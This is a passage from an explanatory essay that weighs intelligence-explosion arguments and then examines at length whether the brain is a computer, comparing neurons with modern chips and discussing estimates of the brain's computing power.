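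### From efficient software to better machines

Pigliucci's complaint that the argument rests on a quantity nobody can measure does not apply to this version. The computation needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, can be measured and has a true zero. It fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

But a model that costs 700 times less to train to GPT-2's level is still only as good as GPT-2. To get a better one, developers have to spend the savings on a larger or longer training run, and the result depends on how capability responds to the added training. "Efficiency" can also refer to different costs. Eth and Davidson's workforce grows when models become cheaper to run, while the GPT-2 figure is for training, and a method that reduces one cost may leave the other unchanged. The first step of their model, in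 which AI matches top human researchers, also requires comparing people with machines. This comparison is narrower than one of general intelligence, but someone still has to decide which parts of research to test and how well the AI must do them.

Cunningham and colleagues raise a more serious problem by dividing capability into a narrow kind, which improves algorithms, and a broad kind, which is useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow kind has to feed back into research. An AI could get much better at speeding up training, where a computer can quickly check whether a change worked, without improving as fast at managing a company or judging a legal dispute. They expect narrow acceleration to come first and think it would probably extend to mathematics and software. It could spread to other fields, for example if the AI found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, but the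 model doesn't guarantee this. In Chalmers's terms, G could explode while many of the capacities people care about, his H, improved slowly.

The narrow loop could also stop before it got very far. Any part of training that AI cannot improve would limit the total gain, as in Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, and some improvements have their own limits. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, research can at most double the program's speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues call short-lived periods of rapid improvement "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others. During a spurt, r could be well above 1 and every published index could be rising quickly, even though the improvement was about to stop.

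## What "computer" means, and whether the brain is one

Pigliucci also objected that brains are not much like computers. An intelligence explosion doesn't require them to be alike, but Chalmers supports his first premise partly by appealing to brain simulation. Researchers who agree on most of the biology still disagree about whether the brain is a computer, largely because they define "computer" differently.

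### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a computer was usually a person who did calculations for a living. In 1936 Alan Turing asked what such a person could work out by following instructions, and described an idealised machine that could do the same. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or containing a symbol. The machine reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which rule it uses next. For example, a machine that adds 1 to a binary number starts at the right-hand end. If it finds a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it finds a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

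Turing also described a universal machine, which reads another machine's table from its own tape and then does whatever that machine would do. Modern computers are universal in this sense, which is why the same laptop can do accounts and play chess. The American logician Alonzo Church had defined computation very differently, but his definition covered exactly the same functions as Turing's, and so did the others that mathematicians tried. Computer scientists therefore accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following a finite list of exact instructions. A function is called computable if a Turing machine can compute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that most functions are not computable, because there are far more functions than possible programs.

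A universal machine needs an unlimited tape, which no real computer has. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can't multiply two numbers that are too long to store. When computer scientists say that the laptop could compute any computable function "in theory", they mean that it could with enough memory and time.

### Being simulated and being a computer

The Church-Turing thesis is about what can be achieved by following instructions. Whether a program can closely approximate a given physical process is a separate question, so the thesis doesn't imply that a computer can simulate anything in nature, as people sometimes assume. A program can also simulate a process that isn't itself a computation, as when forecasters simulate a storm, so it is a mistake to infer from that assumption that everything in nature, including the brain, is a computer.

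The neuroscientist Romain Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, discusses the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for how the voltage across a neuron's membrane changes. A computer solves these equations by calculating a new voltage at each tiny step of time, whereas the membrane's voltage changes continuously, as a planet's position does. Brette therefore calls the equations a model of the neuron and reserves "algorithm" for a procedure made up of elementary steps. His distinction supports Pigliucci's complaint that people stretch "algorithm" until it explains nothing.

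An object can compute a function without following an algorithm. Brette's blog post *What is computational neuroscience?* describes a sealed box of gas with a heater and a pressure gauge. Pressure is proportional to temperature, so heating the gas from 300 to 600 kelvin doubles the reading, and someone could use the box to multiply. The box produces the right answer by physics, with no sequence of steps. So even if a brain's responses match a computable function, the brain may not use an algorithm to produce them.

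So the brain might not be a computer even though a computer could simulate it. Chalmers's argument requires only that the simulation be possible.

### Could a brain compute anything computable?

In 2022 Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap, who work on the connections between neuroscience and AI, argued that the brain is literally a computer. As Brette quotes it, they define a computer as "some physical machinery that can in theory compute any computable function". They gave two main reasons for thinking that brains qualify. First, a person with pencil and paper can carry out any program by hand, given enough time. Second, artificial neural networks can implement any computable function, so real networks of neurons, which are presumably at least as capable, should be able to as well. They agreed that brains work nothing like laptops, and concluded that the dispute is about words.

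The argument from pencil and paper is sound, but it applies only to people who have learned to follow instructions. A cat or a newborn baby can't run a program by hand, though its brain is made of the same kinds of cells as an adult's. Few adults could multiply two ten-digit numbers without the paper, so it isn't obvious that the brain alone is the universal machine.

The argument from neural networks is weaker. Suppose an artificial unit adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. The unit computes "and" if the threshold is 2, because both inputs have to be 1, and "or" if the threshold is 1. Somebody has to change the threshold to switch it from one function to the other. Similarly, a network can implement any computable function only in the sense that its units could be arranged and adjusted to do so. Brette objects that the same is true of a large pile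 of electronic components, since somebody could wire them into a circuit for any computable function, yet nobody would call the pile a computer. To make it one, somebody would have to add a way for a user to choose the function by giving instructions.

### Who would program the brain?

Brette therefore defines a computer as a programmable machine and asks who programs the brain. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield thought the brain was literally a computer because he believed a separate mind programmed it, which few neuroscientists now believe.

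In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* from his 2026 book, Brette rejects two other candidates, evolution and learning. Evolution preserves random changes that happen to work, rather than writing instructions with a goal in view. The genome specifies proteins and constrains how the brain develops, but it doesn't list synapses and their strengths. Learning changes synapses through particular biological processes, so it can't install just any program, such as one that would let a cat play chess.

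He also argues that the brain has no clear division between program and machine. In a simple model of a neural network, the researcher sets the connection strengths and holds them fixed while the units become active, so the strengths resemble a program. In a brain, nobody sets the strengths from outside, and they change along with everything else.

Who programs the brain matters less than Brette suggests. Engineers sometimes produce software by making random changes and keeping whatever works best, and the machine running it is still a computer. The more important question is whether the machine would follow different instructions if it received them. A cat's brain wouldn't, so Brette's conclusion holds for cats. People are a harder case for him. In 2022 he allowed that an educated person who can execute a list of instructions might literally be a computer in a trivial sense, but the book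 says that neither a brain nor a person can be one. His earlier position seems better, because an employer could once have given a human computer a new procedure every morning.

Brette's definition also excludes a basic pocket calculator, which computes but isn't programmable. He notes that philosophers therefore usually ask whether the brain computes, rather than whether it is a computer. David Marr, a pioneer of computational neuroscience, thought it misleading to call the brain a computer without qualification and preferred to call it an information-processing device.

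### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Anyone who says that the brain computes needs a way to tell which physical objects compute. On the simplest account, an object performs a computation if its physical states can be matched, in order, to the states of the computation. This condition is far too easy to meet. Suppose a rock in the morning sun warms from 10 degrees to 11, 12 and 13. If we label 10 and 12 as "0" and 11 and 13 as "1", the rock passes through 0, 1, 0, 1 and so counts as running a program that switches a bit on and off.

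The philosopher Hilary Putnam turned this into a general argument in 1988, using finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument with the example of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Outside influences such as gravity and radiation keep changing any rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Its states during the seven minutes can be labelled s₁ to s₇. If A stands for "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B for "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, so on this argument it counts as running an automaton that alternates between A and B. Other groupings would match it to any other automaton that takes no input.

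John Searle similarly claimed that, under a suitable interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. Shagrir, in *Computation Implementation Cognition*, says that such claims imply that a human and a rock have the same functional organisation. If the claims were correct, the brain would run a program, but this would tell us nothing about brains.

The person who draws up the pairing does all the computing. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a forum post, points out that a list of whole numbers would pass the same test, because anyone who already knows a program's steps can pair the first with 1, the second with 2, and so on. Someone who wanted to use Searle's wall to write a letter would therefore first have to run WordStar somewhere else. *Does Every Physical System Compute?* similarly asks why nobody has ever shown a rock doing a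 nontrivial computation in a useful way.

### Chalmers's condition on causes

Chalmers replies that matching one sequence of states is not enough. The physical states have to cause one another in the pattern that the program specifies, including in circumstances that never arise. For example, a calculator that shows 5 after someone enters 2 + 3 would have shown 9 if they had entered 2 + 7. Putnam's rock fails this test because state A might not have led to state B if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03. The rock also has nothing that corresponds to the parts of a program that didn't run.

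He then tries to repair Putnam's argument. He supposes that the rock contains a "clock", a part that goes reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a "dial", a part that stays in whichever of its many positions it is put. Radioactive decay might provide the clock, and a scratch on the surface might serve as the dial. Chalmers proves that any object with both would run every automaton that takes no input, even under his stricter test. He concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind, because they can only go through a fixed sequence of states, whereas a person would have acted differently if things had gone differently.

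Requiring input rules out ordinary rocks, but some systems would still wrongly count as running a program. For example, one program might answer 0 to every number, while another works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 anyway. A machine running the first program would count as running the second if it also had a dial and kept a record of its inputs, although it never tests whether a number is prime. In the same way, Block's machine for looking up conversations might count as running any program that gives the same replies.

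Chalmers therefore requires a program's states to have parts, like the squares of a tape. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions must affect one another as the program specifies. In principle, a system could still meet these requirements without running the program. With three parts, for example, each part could store a complete record of all three at every step, but the system would then triple in size each time and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. No physical object could be such a system, but Chalmers admits that his definition wrongly counts them and suggests that it needs a further condition.

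Some writers, including Bishop in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, criticise the condition on unrealised possibilities. Chalmers himself mentions that the philosopher Tim Maudlin finds it hard to believe that blocking a connection in an inactive part of a system could alter its conscious experience. That may be a problem for theories that explain consciousness by computation. It is much less of a problem for the ordinary idea of computing, because a card with "5" printed on it doesn't add 2 and 3 if it would show "5" for any other numbers too.

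Chalmers's account still implies that every object computes something, since every object has some causal structure. In *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, Campbell and Yang note that many people think a similar result makes computation a trivial notion. Chalmers accepts the result because very few objects perform any particular complicated computation. This is a good answer to Putnam and Searle, but it means that "the brain computes" is uninformative unless we also say what it computes.

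### A calculator, a stomach and a neuron

Some philosophers want an account of computation in which rocks don't compute at all. The best known is the mechanistic account, which Gualtiero Piccinini has developed since 2007. It applies only to mechanisms whose parts have functions, as the parts of a machine or an organ do. Such a mechanism computes if one of its functions is to process signals according to a rule that depends only on features that signals in other materials could also have. For example, engineers have built computers from gears, valves and transistors, all of which can carry out the same rule for adding numbers.

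A calculator satisfies this account. If a fault makes it show 2 + 2 = 5, we can say it has miscomputed, because its function is to add. On Chalmers's account, the faulty calculator is correctly computing some other function, which seems a less natural description.

A stomach also has parts with functions, but it doesn't compute. Its function is to break down particular substances, and wires arranged to have the same pattern of causes would not digest anything. On Chalmers's account, however, a stomach does perform some computation, because it has a causal structure.

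A neuron is more like a calculator in this respect, because the next cell responds largely to the pattern of signals that reaches it. Cochlear implants show that this pattern can come from a different source. They stimulate the auditory nerve with electrical pulses in place of the ear's damaged sensory cells, and many users can understand speech. A neuron also takes in glucose and repairs its membrane, but these activities, like digestion, are not computation.

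The mechanistic account depends on what gives a part its function. If function comes from history, meaning a designer's intention or natural selection, then an exact copy of a calculator would not compute if the copy had formed by accident, even though it gave the right answers. If function is whatever an observer finds useful, Searle's wall may again count as a computer. Defenders of the account need a theory of function that avoids both results.

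Corey Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, defines computation in terms of representation instead. In his view, a device computes if it manipulates things that represent something else, and does so through the property that does the representing. If voltages represent numbers in a circuit, changing the voltages can be a computation, but heating the circuit isn't. His example from biology is a moth with an ear neuron that fires faster as a hunting bat's calls grow louder. At low rates the moth steers away from the sound, and at high rates it folds its wings or flies erratically. The firing rate represents how close the bat is, and the moth's nervous system uses that rate to select a response.

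Representation has to mean more than reliable correlation, or nearly everything would compute again. The height of mercury in a thermometer, for example, also varies with what it measures. The moth's signal is a better candidate than most because the moth uses it and it can be wrong, as when a harmless loud noise makes the moth dive. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that computer science doesn't seem to require representation, since a program can rearrange meaningless letters. Maley accepts that theorists study such programs, but reserves "computer" for devices whose symbols stand for something.

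The definitions give different results for the same objects. The first two define a computer, and the others define computing.

| Definition | Basic calculator | Stomach | Neuron | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could compute any computable function | No | No | No | Yes, in a trained person with paper |
| Can be programmed (Brette) | No | No | No | No |
| Has the causal structure of some automaton (Chalmers) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
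| Has the function of processing signals by a rule that doesn't depend on the material (Piccinini) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulates representations in the right way (Maley) | Yes | No | Yes, in the moth | Yes |

### Digital, analogue and neural computation

If the brain computes, it need not work the way a laptop does. A digital computer processes strings of separate symbols, and the position of each symbol matters. It could represent the number 86 as 01010110, with five volts for each 1 and none for each 0. If one of the voltages drops from 5 to 4.8, the number is still 86. An analogue computer represents a quantity by the size of another quantity. It could represent 86 by 86 volts, and a drop of 0.2 volts would then change the number to 85.8.

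Analogue devices are much older than electronics. A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths. To multiply 2 by 3, the user slides one scale along another to add a length proportional to the logarithm of 2 (0.301) to one proportional to the logarithm of 3 (0.477). The total corresponds to the logarithm of 6 (0.778), so the user reads off 6. Nobody can program a slide rule, and it can't compute every computable function, but human computers used slide rules to compute. Maley uses analogue devices to argue, against Brette and against Richards and Lillicrap, that computing requires neither a program nor universality. *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* says Turing was familiar with differential analysers, analogue machines that solved equations by using continuous quantities.

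In *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013), Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar argue that neural computation is neither digital nor analogue, but a kind of its own that needs its own mathematics. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had treated neurons as digital in 1943, when they proposed that networks of neurons carry out logical operations, because a neuron either sends a pulse, or spike, or doesn't. Piccinini and Bahar object that a digital signal is a string of digits, while the information in a series of spikes is often graded, because a neuron can fire at 40 spikes a second, or 41, or 60. They say neural signals aren't analogue either, because most consist of separate spikes and an analogue signal is continuous.

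Being able to write the brain's spikes as digits does not show that the brain uses them as digits. A defender of the digital view could divide time into milliseconds and write 1 for a spike and 0 for no spike. As binary numbers, 110 is six and 011 is three, but a cell that responds only to the number of spikes in those three milliseconds would treat the two patterns alike. Other cells are sensitive to timing, but neuroscientists have not found a brain-wide clock that divides time into numbered positions, as a processor's clock does.

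The objection from the analogue side is stronger. Maley argues that analogue signals needn't be continuous, as long as the size of one quantity represents the size of another. An hourglass with a few large grains would still measure time by the amount of sand that had fallen. By this definition, the moth's firing rate is analogue. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis*, Piccinini accepts Maley's main conclusion under Maley's definition of "analogue", so their remaining disagreement is mostly about wording. Some neurons are analogue even in Piccinini's sense, so he limits his claim to typical neural signals. The light-sensitive cells of the human eye, for example, signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes.

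A digital machine might still be able to do what a brain does. Music is continuous, but digital recordings reproduce it closely enough that most listeners can't hear a difference. Whether a digital program could reproduce the brain's signals closely enough depends on how much precision the brain's behaviour requires.

### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that minds can do what no program can, and Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books from 1989 onwards. They rely on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which derive statements from fixed axioms by fixed rules, as a program could. Gödel showed that for any such system that can express basic arithmetic and never contradicts itself, one can construct a statement about numbers that is true but that the system cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose hold that a human mathematician can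 see that the statement is true, whichever system it was constructed for. They conclude that the human mind is not such a system.

The usual reply is that the mathematician knows the statement is true only if she knows that the system is free of contradictions. The system itself can prove that the statement is true if the system has no contradictions, so to go further, she would have to establish that it has none. She can do so for some simple systems, but if her own mind were a formal system, it would be enormously complicated, and she would have no way to check it. People also often contradict themselves, and the theorem doesn't limit systems that do. A program that makes plausible guesses and is sometimes wrong, as mathematicians are, is not a perfect prover of theorems either.

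Penrose went on to suggest that the brain uses some physical process that no computer can simulate, but nobody has found such a process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every computing machine built so far computes only what a Turing machine can. Radioactive decay can produce a random sequence that no program would generate, but nobody can use it to find the answer to a chosen problem. Chalmers pointed out that if the brain did contain a process like the one Penrose suggested, engineers might be able to use it too.

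### Whether the dispute is only about words

Richards and Lillicrap are partly right that the dispute is about the meaning of a word. Brette would agree with them that a trained person can carry out a program by hand and that no brain works like a laptop. They say that the brain is a computer and he says that it isn't, but this disagreement doesn't lead them to predict different results for any experiment.

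In *Metaphors We Live By*, Alex Gomez-Marin (2022) thinks it is a mistake to end the discussion there, because the words scientists use affect what they notice. He points out that the comparison differs between languages. In 1955 IBM's French marketers avoided a name too close to "calculator" and chose a word that became *ordinateur*, which suggests someone who puts things in order. Calling the brain a computer may therefore make an English speaker think first of calculation and a French speaker think first of organisation.

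The effect on research is clearest when "the brain computes" means that it follows an algorithm. A sound from the right reaches the right ear a fraction of a millisecond before it reaches the left. A neuroscientist who expects the brain to locate sounds with an algorithm, for example, will look for cells whose activity encodes this delay, and for other cells that use that activity to work out a direction. Brette doubts that perception generally consists of such steps, and a neuroscientist who agreed with him might instead study how the sound at each ear changes as the listener turns towards it. Experiments can help to decide between these views. If researchers alter the activity that supposedly encodes the delay, and the listener's turn is then off by the expected amount, that is evidence for a code. If the activity varies with the delay but altering it has no effect on behaviour, the researchers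 have found a correlation that the brain may not use.

The same applies to programs. If the brain had something like software, researchers should be able to identify one part that specifies what the brain does and another that carries it out, and changing the first should produce new behaviour without rebuilding the second. A spoken instruction has roughly this effect on a person, who can sort cards by colour and, a moment later, by number. There is no such evidence for most of what brains do, such as controlling balance. *Cognitive Science and the Different Kinds of Computation* recommends asking which kind of computation the brain performs. This is a better question than whether the brain computes, because different answers lead to different predictions.

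A digital computer can keep a number unchanged at one address while several programs read it. If the brain stored symbols this way, neuroscientists could hope to find where a particular fact is kept, separate from the cells that use it. But if memories consist mostly of changes to the same synapses that process new signals, there may be no such place, and learning one thing can alter how well a person remembers another.

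## Brains and processors as physical machines

A brain is made of wet cells that each signal, on average, at most a few times a second, while a processor is made of solid switches that can change billions of times a second. Despite these differences, the modern comparison between the two began with a paper that treated neurons as switches.

### McCulloch and Pitts's logical neurons

*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) describes an idealised neuron that fires if enough of its synapses are active at once, wherever they are on the cell, unless an inhibitory synapse is also active. Each synapse delays the signal by one step, and the connections never change.

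One of their examples comes from an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment can feel hot, but feels cold if it stays there. Suppose a person feels cold only after two steps of cold in a row. The cold receptor then needs two routes to an output neuron, one direct and one through a relay neuron that fires a step later. The output neuron has a threshold of 2, so it computes "and".

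| Step | Cold receptor | Relay neuron | Output neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| 2 | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| 3 | Silent | Fires | Fires |

At step 2 the receptor and the relay fire together, and the output neuron fires one step later. If the object had touched the skin only at step 1, the two signals would have arrived separately and the output neuron would not have fired.

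McCulloch and Pitts proved that one can design a network of such neurons to detect any logical combination of earlier inputs, as long as the combination does not hold when every input is silent. They also showed that different assumptions about neurons often don't change what networks can compute. For example, if inhibition only raises a neuron's threshold instead of preventing it from firing, a different network can still give the same results, though perhaps not in the same time.

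McCulloch and Pitts replaced networks that learn with imaginary ones whose connections were fixed, but they warned that they were not claiming the brain works this way: "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation".

### Von Neumann's comparison

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the first modern computers, compared them with the brain in *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), the unfinished text of lectures he never delivered, published after his death. Like McCulloch and Pitts, he began by treating nerve pulses as digital, but he thought closer study made it less clear that they were.

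In von Neumann's time, vacuum tubes and transistors were already 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than neurons, but neurons were 100 million to a billion times better in size and energy use. Von Neumann concluded that an efficient brain would use many slow parts at the same time, while an efficient computer would use fewer, faster parts and do most things in sequence.

Von Neumann was more surprised by the brain's low precision. Nerves often represent the strength of a stimulus by how frequently they fire, which he thought could convey only two or three decimal digits. Computers of his time worked with ten or twelve, because errors grow during a long calculation. An error that doubles at every step grows eightfold in three steps but about a millionfold in twenty. The retina reorganises an image in only three steps, so he inferred that the brain relies on much shorter chains of calculation than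 ordinary mathematics does.

He wrote that no known computer could work reliably at such low precision. That is no longer true, since computers can run language models using 8-bit numbers, which have only 256 possible values.

### The brain and a present-day chip

The chip in this table is Nvidia's B200, introduced in 2024 for AI work. Its figures come from Nvidia's specifications. Most of the brain's figures come from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy. The brain's power figure comes from *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*.

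| Feature | Human brain | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | About 86 billion neurons (disputed) | 208 billion transistors |
| Connections | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | A few per transistor |
| Rate | 0.1 to 1 spikes a second on average | Nearly 2 billion clock cycles a second |
| Power | 15 to 25 watts | About 1,000 watts |
| Precision | Perhaps 1 to 7 bits | 4 to 64 bits, as the program requires |
| Memory | Largely in the synapses | 192 gigabytes, mostly apart from the processing units |

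Programmable computers are universal, so a computer's hardware limits what it can compute only if it has too little memory, or if the task depends on a physical process that no program can imitate closely enough. Other hardware differences affect only speed and cost.

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that four brains can establish little. The counts had a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, so the average has a standard error of 8.1/√4, or about 4 billion. With only four brains, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.2 standard errors each way, from 73 to 99 billion. A second study, of five women, gave an average of only 67 billion. Lent (2025), whose group did the second study, nevertheless defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*.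 He cites the difficulty of studying human brains after death, but also recommends using such estimates cautiously.

The dispute hardly affects comparisons with computers, because estimates of the number of synapses already differ tenfold. Having more neurons also doesn't guarantee more intelligence. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, 251 billion of them in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The rest of the brain had about 6 billion, while *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives 16 billion for the human cerebral cortex alone. The number of parts in a machine limits how much it can store and so can affect what it can compute, but engineers can add memory.

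Signalling speed affects only how long a computation takes. By McCulloch and Pitts's figures, a signal takes more than half a millisecond to cross a synapse and travels along a nerve fibre at speeds from under 1 to over 150 metres a second. The B200 completes about a million clock cycles in half a millisecond.

The brain makes up for slow parts by using many of them at once, but modern AI chips also do many operations in parallel. The B200 can do about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or more than two million in every clock cycle, so von Neumann's contrast between parallel brains and serial computers no longer applies. A serial machine can also produce the same result as a parallel one by updating each part in turn, provided it stores the old values until it has finished, though this takes more time and memory.

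In von Neumann's time, a transistor used about a tenth of a watt, 100 million times as much as he estimated a neuron used. Nvidia's B200 chip uses about 5 billionths of a watt per transistor, only about 20 times as much as a brain uses per neuron. But a neuron with thousands of synapses does more than a transistor, as von Neumann recognised when he suggested counting synapses instead of neurons.

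The low precision of neural signals makes them easier for a digital machine to reproduce. Carlsmith cites an estimate that noise limits a neuron's voltage to carrying 6 or 7 bits, and guesses that 8-bit operations would be enough. Synapses are noisy too. When a pulse arrives, the chance that a given site will release neurotransmitter can be below 10% or above 90%. A program can imitate this by drawing random numbers. Carlsmith doubts that doing so would add much computation, though one neuroscientist he consulted thought the brain might control the noise in complicated ways.

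Most computers keep memory separate from their processing units. When a B200 chip writes text for one user, it may have to read nearly all of a language model's weights for every fragment of text. If the weights fill its memory, this takes about 24 milliseconds, enough time for the chip to do about 10¹⁴ operations. The calculation needs only about two operations per weight, so more than 99% of that capacity goes unused. Companies reduce the waste by serving many users at once. A brain stores the strength of a synapse where the signal passes through, so it doesn't need to fetch that value from elsewhere. This difference in where memory is kept affects a machine's speed and cost but doesn't change what it can compute.

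The amount of memory matters more. If each synapse stores 4.7 bits, which is one estimate of the minimum, the brain's synapses hold about 60 to 600 terabytes, roughly the memory of 300 to 3,000 B200s. Von Neumann's estimate was much higher, at 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits, because he assumed that 10¹⁰ neurons each took in 14 bits a second for 60 years and that the brain never truly forgot anything.

The brain's chemistry and growth have the least obvious equivalents in a chip. Some of the brain's chemical signals spread through the space between cells and affect whole groups of neurons. Synapses and some neurons also grow and die, whereas the transistors in a finished chip stay where they are. But a program can represent the concentration of a chemical as a number and a new synapse as another entry in a list. Including these details could greatly increase the computation needed to imitate a brain. The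 chemistry would limit what a computer could do only if it included something that no program could approximate, like the undiscovered process that Penrose suggested.

### How much one neuron does

McCulloch and Pitts assumed that whether a neuron fires depends only on how many of its synapses are active, not on where they are. Von Neumann suspected that position matters too. For example, suppose a neuron has inputs a and b on one branch and c and d on another, and fires only if both inputs on the same branch are active. A neuron that just compares the weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold cannot do this. The four weights would have to add up to at least twice the threshold, because a and b together make the neuron fire, and so do c and d. But they would also have to add up to less than twice the threshold, because a and c together do not make it fire, and neither do b and d.

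Three simple neurons can compute the same result as a complicated neuron with two branches. Two of them each compute "and" for one branch, and the third computes "or" from their outputs. A complicated neuron may therefore replace several simple ones without computing anything that they could not compute together.

In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to find out how many simple units it takes to imitate one real neuron. They trained artificial networks to predict from incoming spikes whether a detailed computer model of a neuron in a rat's cortex would fire in each millisecond. An accurate imitation needed between five and eight layers of units. One successful network had seven layers of 128 units, or 896 in all.

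Much of the complexity came from the NMDA receptor. It opens properly only when the voltage around it is already raised, so nearby inputs can strengthen one another, as they do in the two-branch example. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

The number of layers they needed depends partly on the kind of network they used, so their result doesn't establish that a neuron is as complex as a deep network, though it is often read that way. In 2023 Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same neuron model with a different design that had about 8,000 adjustable numbers instead of millions. Both groups imitated a model, so neither directly measured how much a living cell does. The 1943 model of a neuron is clearly too simple, but nobody knows by how much.

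### Estimating the brain's computing power

Carlsmith wanted to know how many operations a second would be enough for a computer to do the tasks that a brain does. His main method multiplies three quantities:

number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

If the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and its neurons average 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second. One reason to assume a low firing rate is that spikes take energy. By one estimate, if the neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

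In the simplest model, a spike adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Counting that addition as one operation gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations a second. More detailed models need more operations. One researcher allows 40 per spike just to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Allowing up to 100 per spike raises the upper figure to 10¹⁷ operations a second, the top of the range Carlsmith finds plausible.

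Other methods provide a rough check. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10⁹ calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Physics suggests an upper bound. Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

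The uncertainty makes it hard to say how efficient the brain is. B200s running at full speed, which real programs rarely reach, would need about 2 watts for 10¹³ operations a second, 220 watts for 10¹⁵ and 22,000 watts for 10¹⁷. The brain's 20 watts could therefore be anywhere from ten times what the chips would need to about a thousandth of it.

Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which can show that a certain number is enough to cross the river, but not whether a better design would need fewer. The bricks also have to be put together correctly to make a bridge. In 2020, a $10,000 chip could do 10¹⁴ operations a second, within his range of estimates, and one B200 exceeds his central figure of 10¹⁵. Either chip would do as many operations a second running a network with random weights, but the output would be nonsense.

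A computer that matched the brain's speed would also need suitable software and enough memory, and the estimate covers neither. One researcher who simulated a brain-sized network could not store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so his program had to regenerate the connections at every step. Training a system also takes far more computation than running it. An image classifier in the report uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Forecasts that predict human-level AI for the year when computers match the brain's speed therefore leave out the software, memory and training it would require.

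### Ten bits a second

The brain's output is tiny compared with these figures. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue that people act at a rate of about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit. Memorising a Rubik's cube to solve it blindfolded gives a similar rate. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so specifying one takes about 65 bits, and an expert can memorise it in about 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second, 100 million times the rate at which people act.

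Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that Zheng and Meister's figure leaves out most of the control of movement, such as the constant adjustments that keep a person upright. A typist's brain also has to coordinate many muscles for every key. Zheng and Meister count the letters the typist chooses but not how the fingers reach them, so the two sides are measuring different things. Ten bits per second is plausible for deliberate choices but too low for everything a body does.

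Even for deliberate choices, a system can do a lot of computation while producing output at a low rate. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second to choose one of perhaps 35 legal moves, a choice that carries about 5 bits of information. If it took three minutes over a move, its output rate was about 0.03 bits a second.

### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists may not be able to work out what brain activity is for with their current methods. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested some of those methods on a machine that engineers already understood. They simulated the 6502, the type of processor in the Atari 2600 games console, running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They could record and disable any of the processor's 3,510 transistors, which is far better access than anyone has to a brain.

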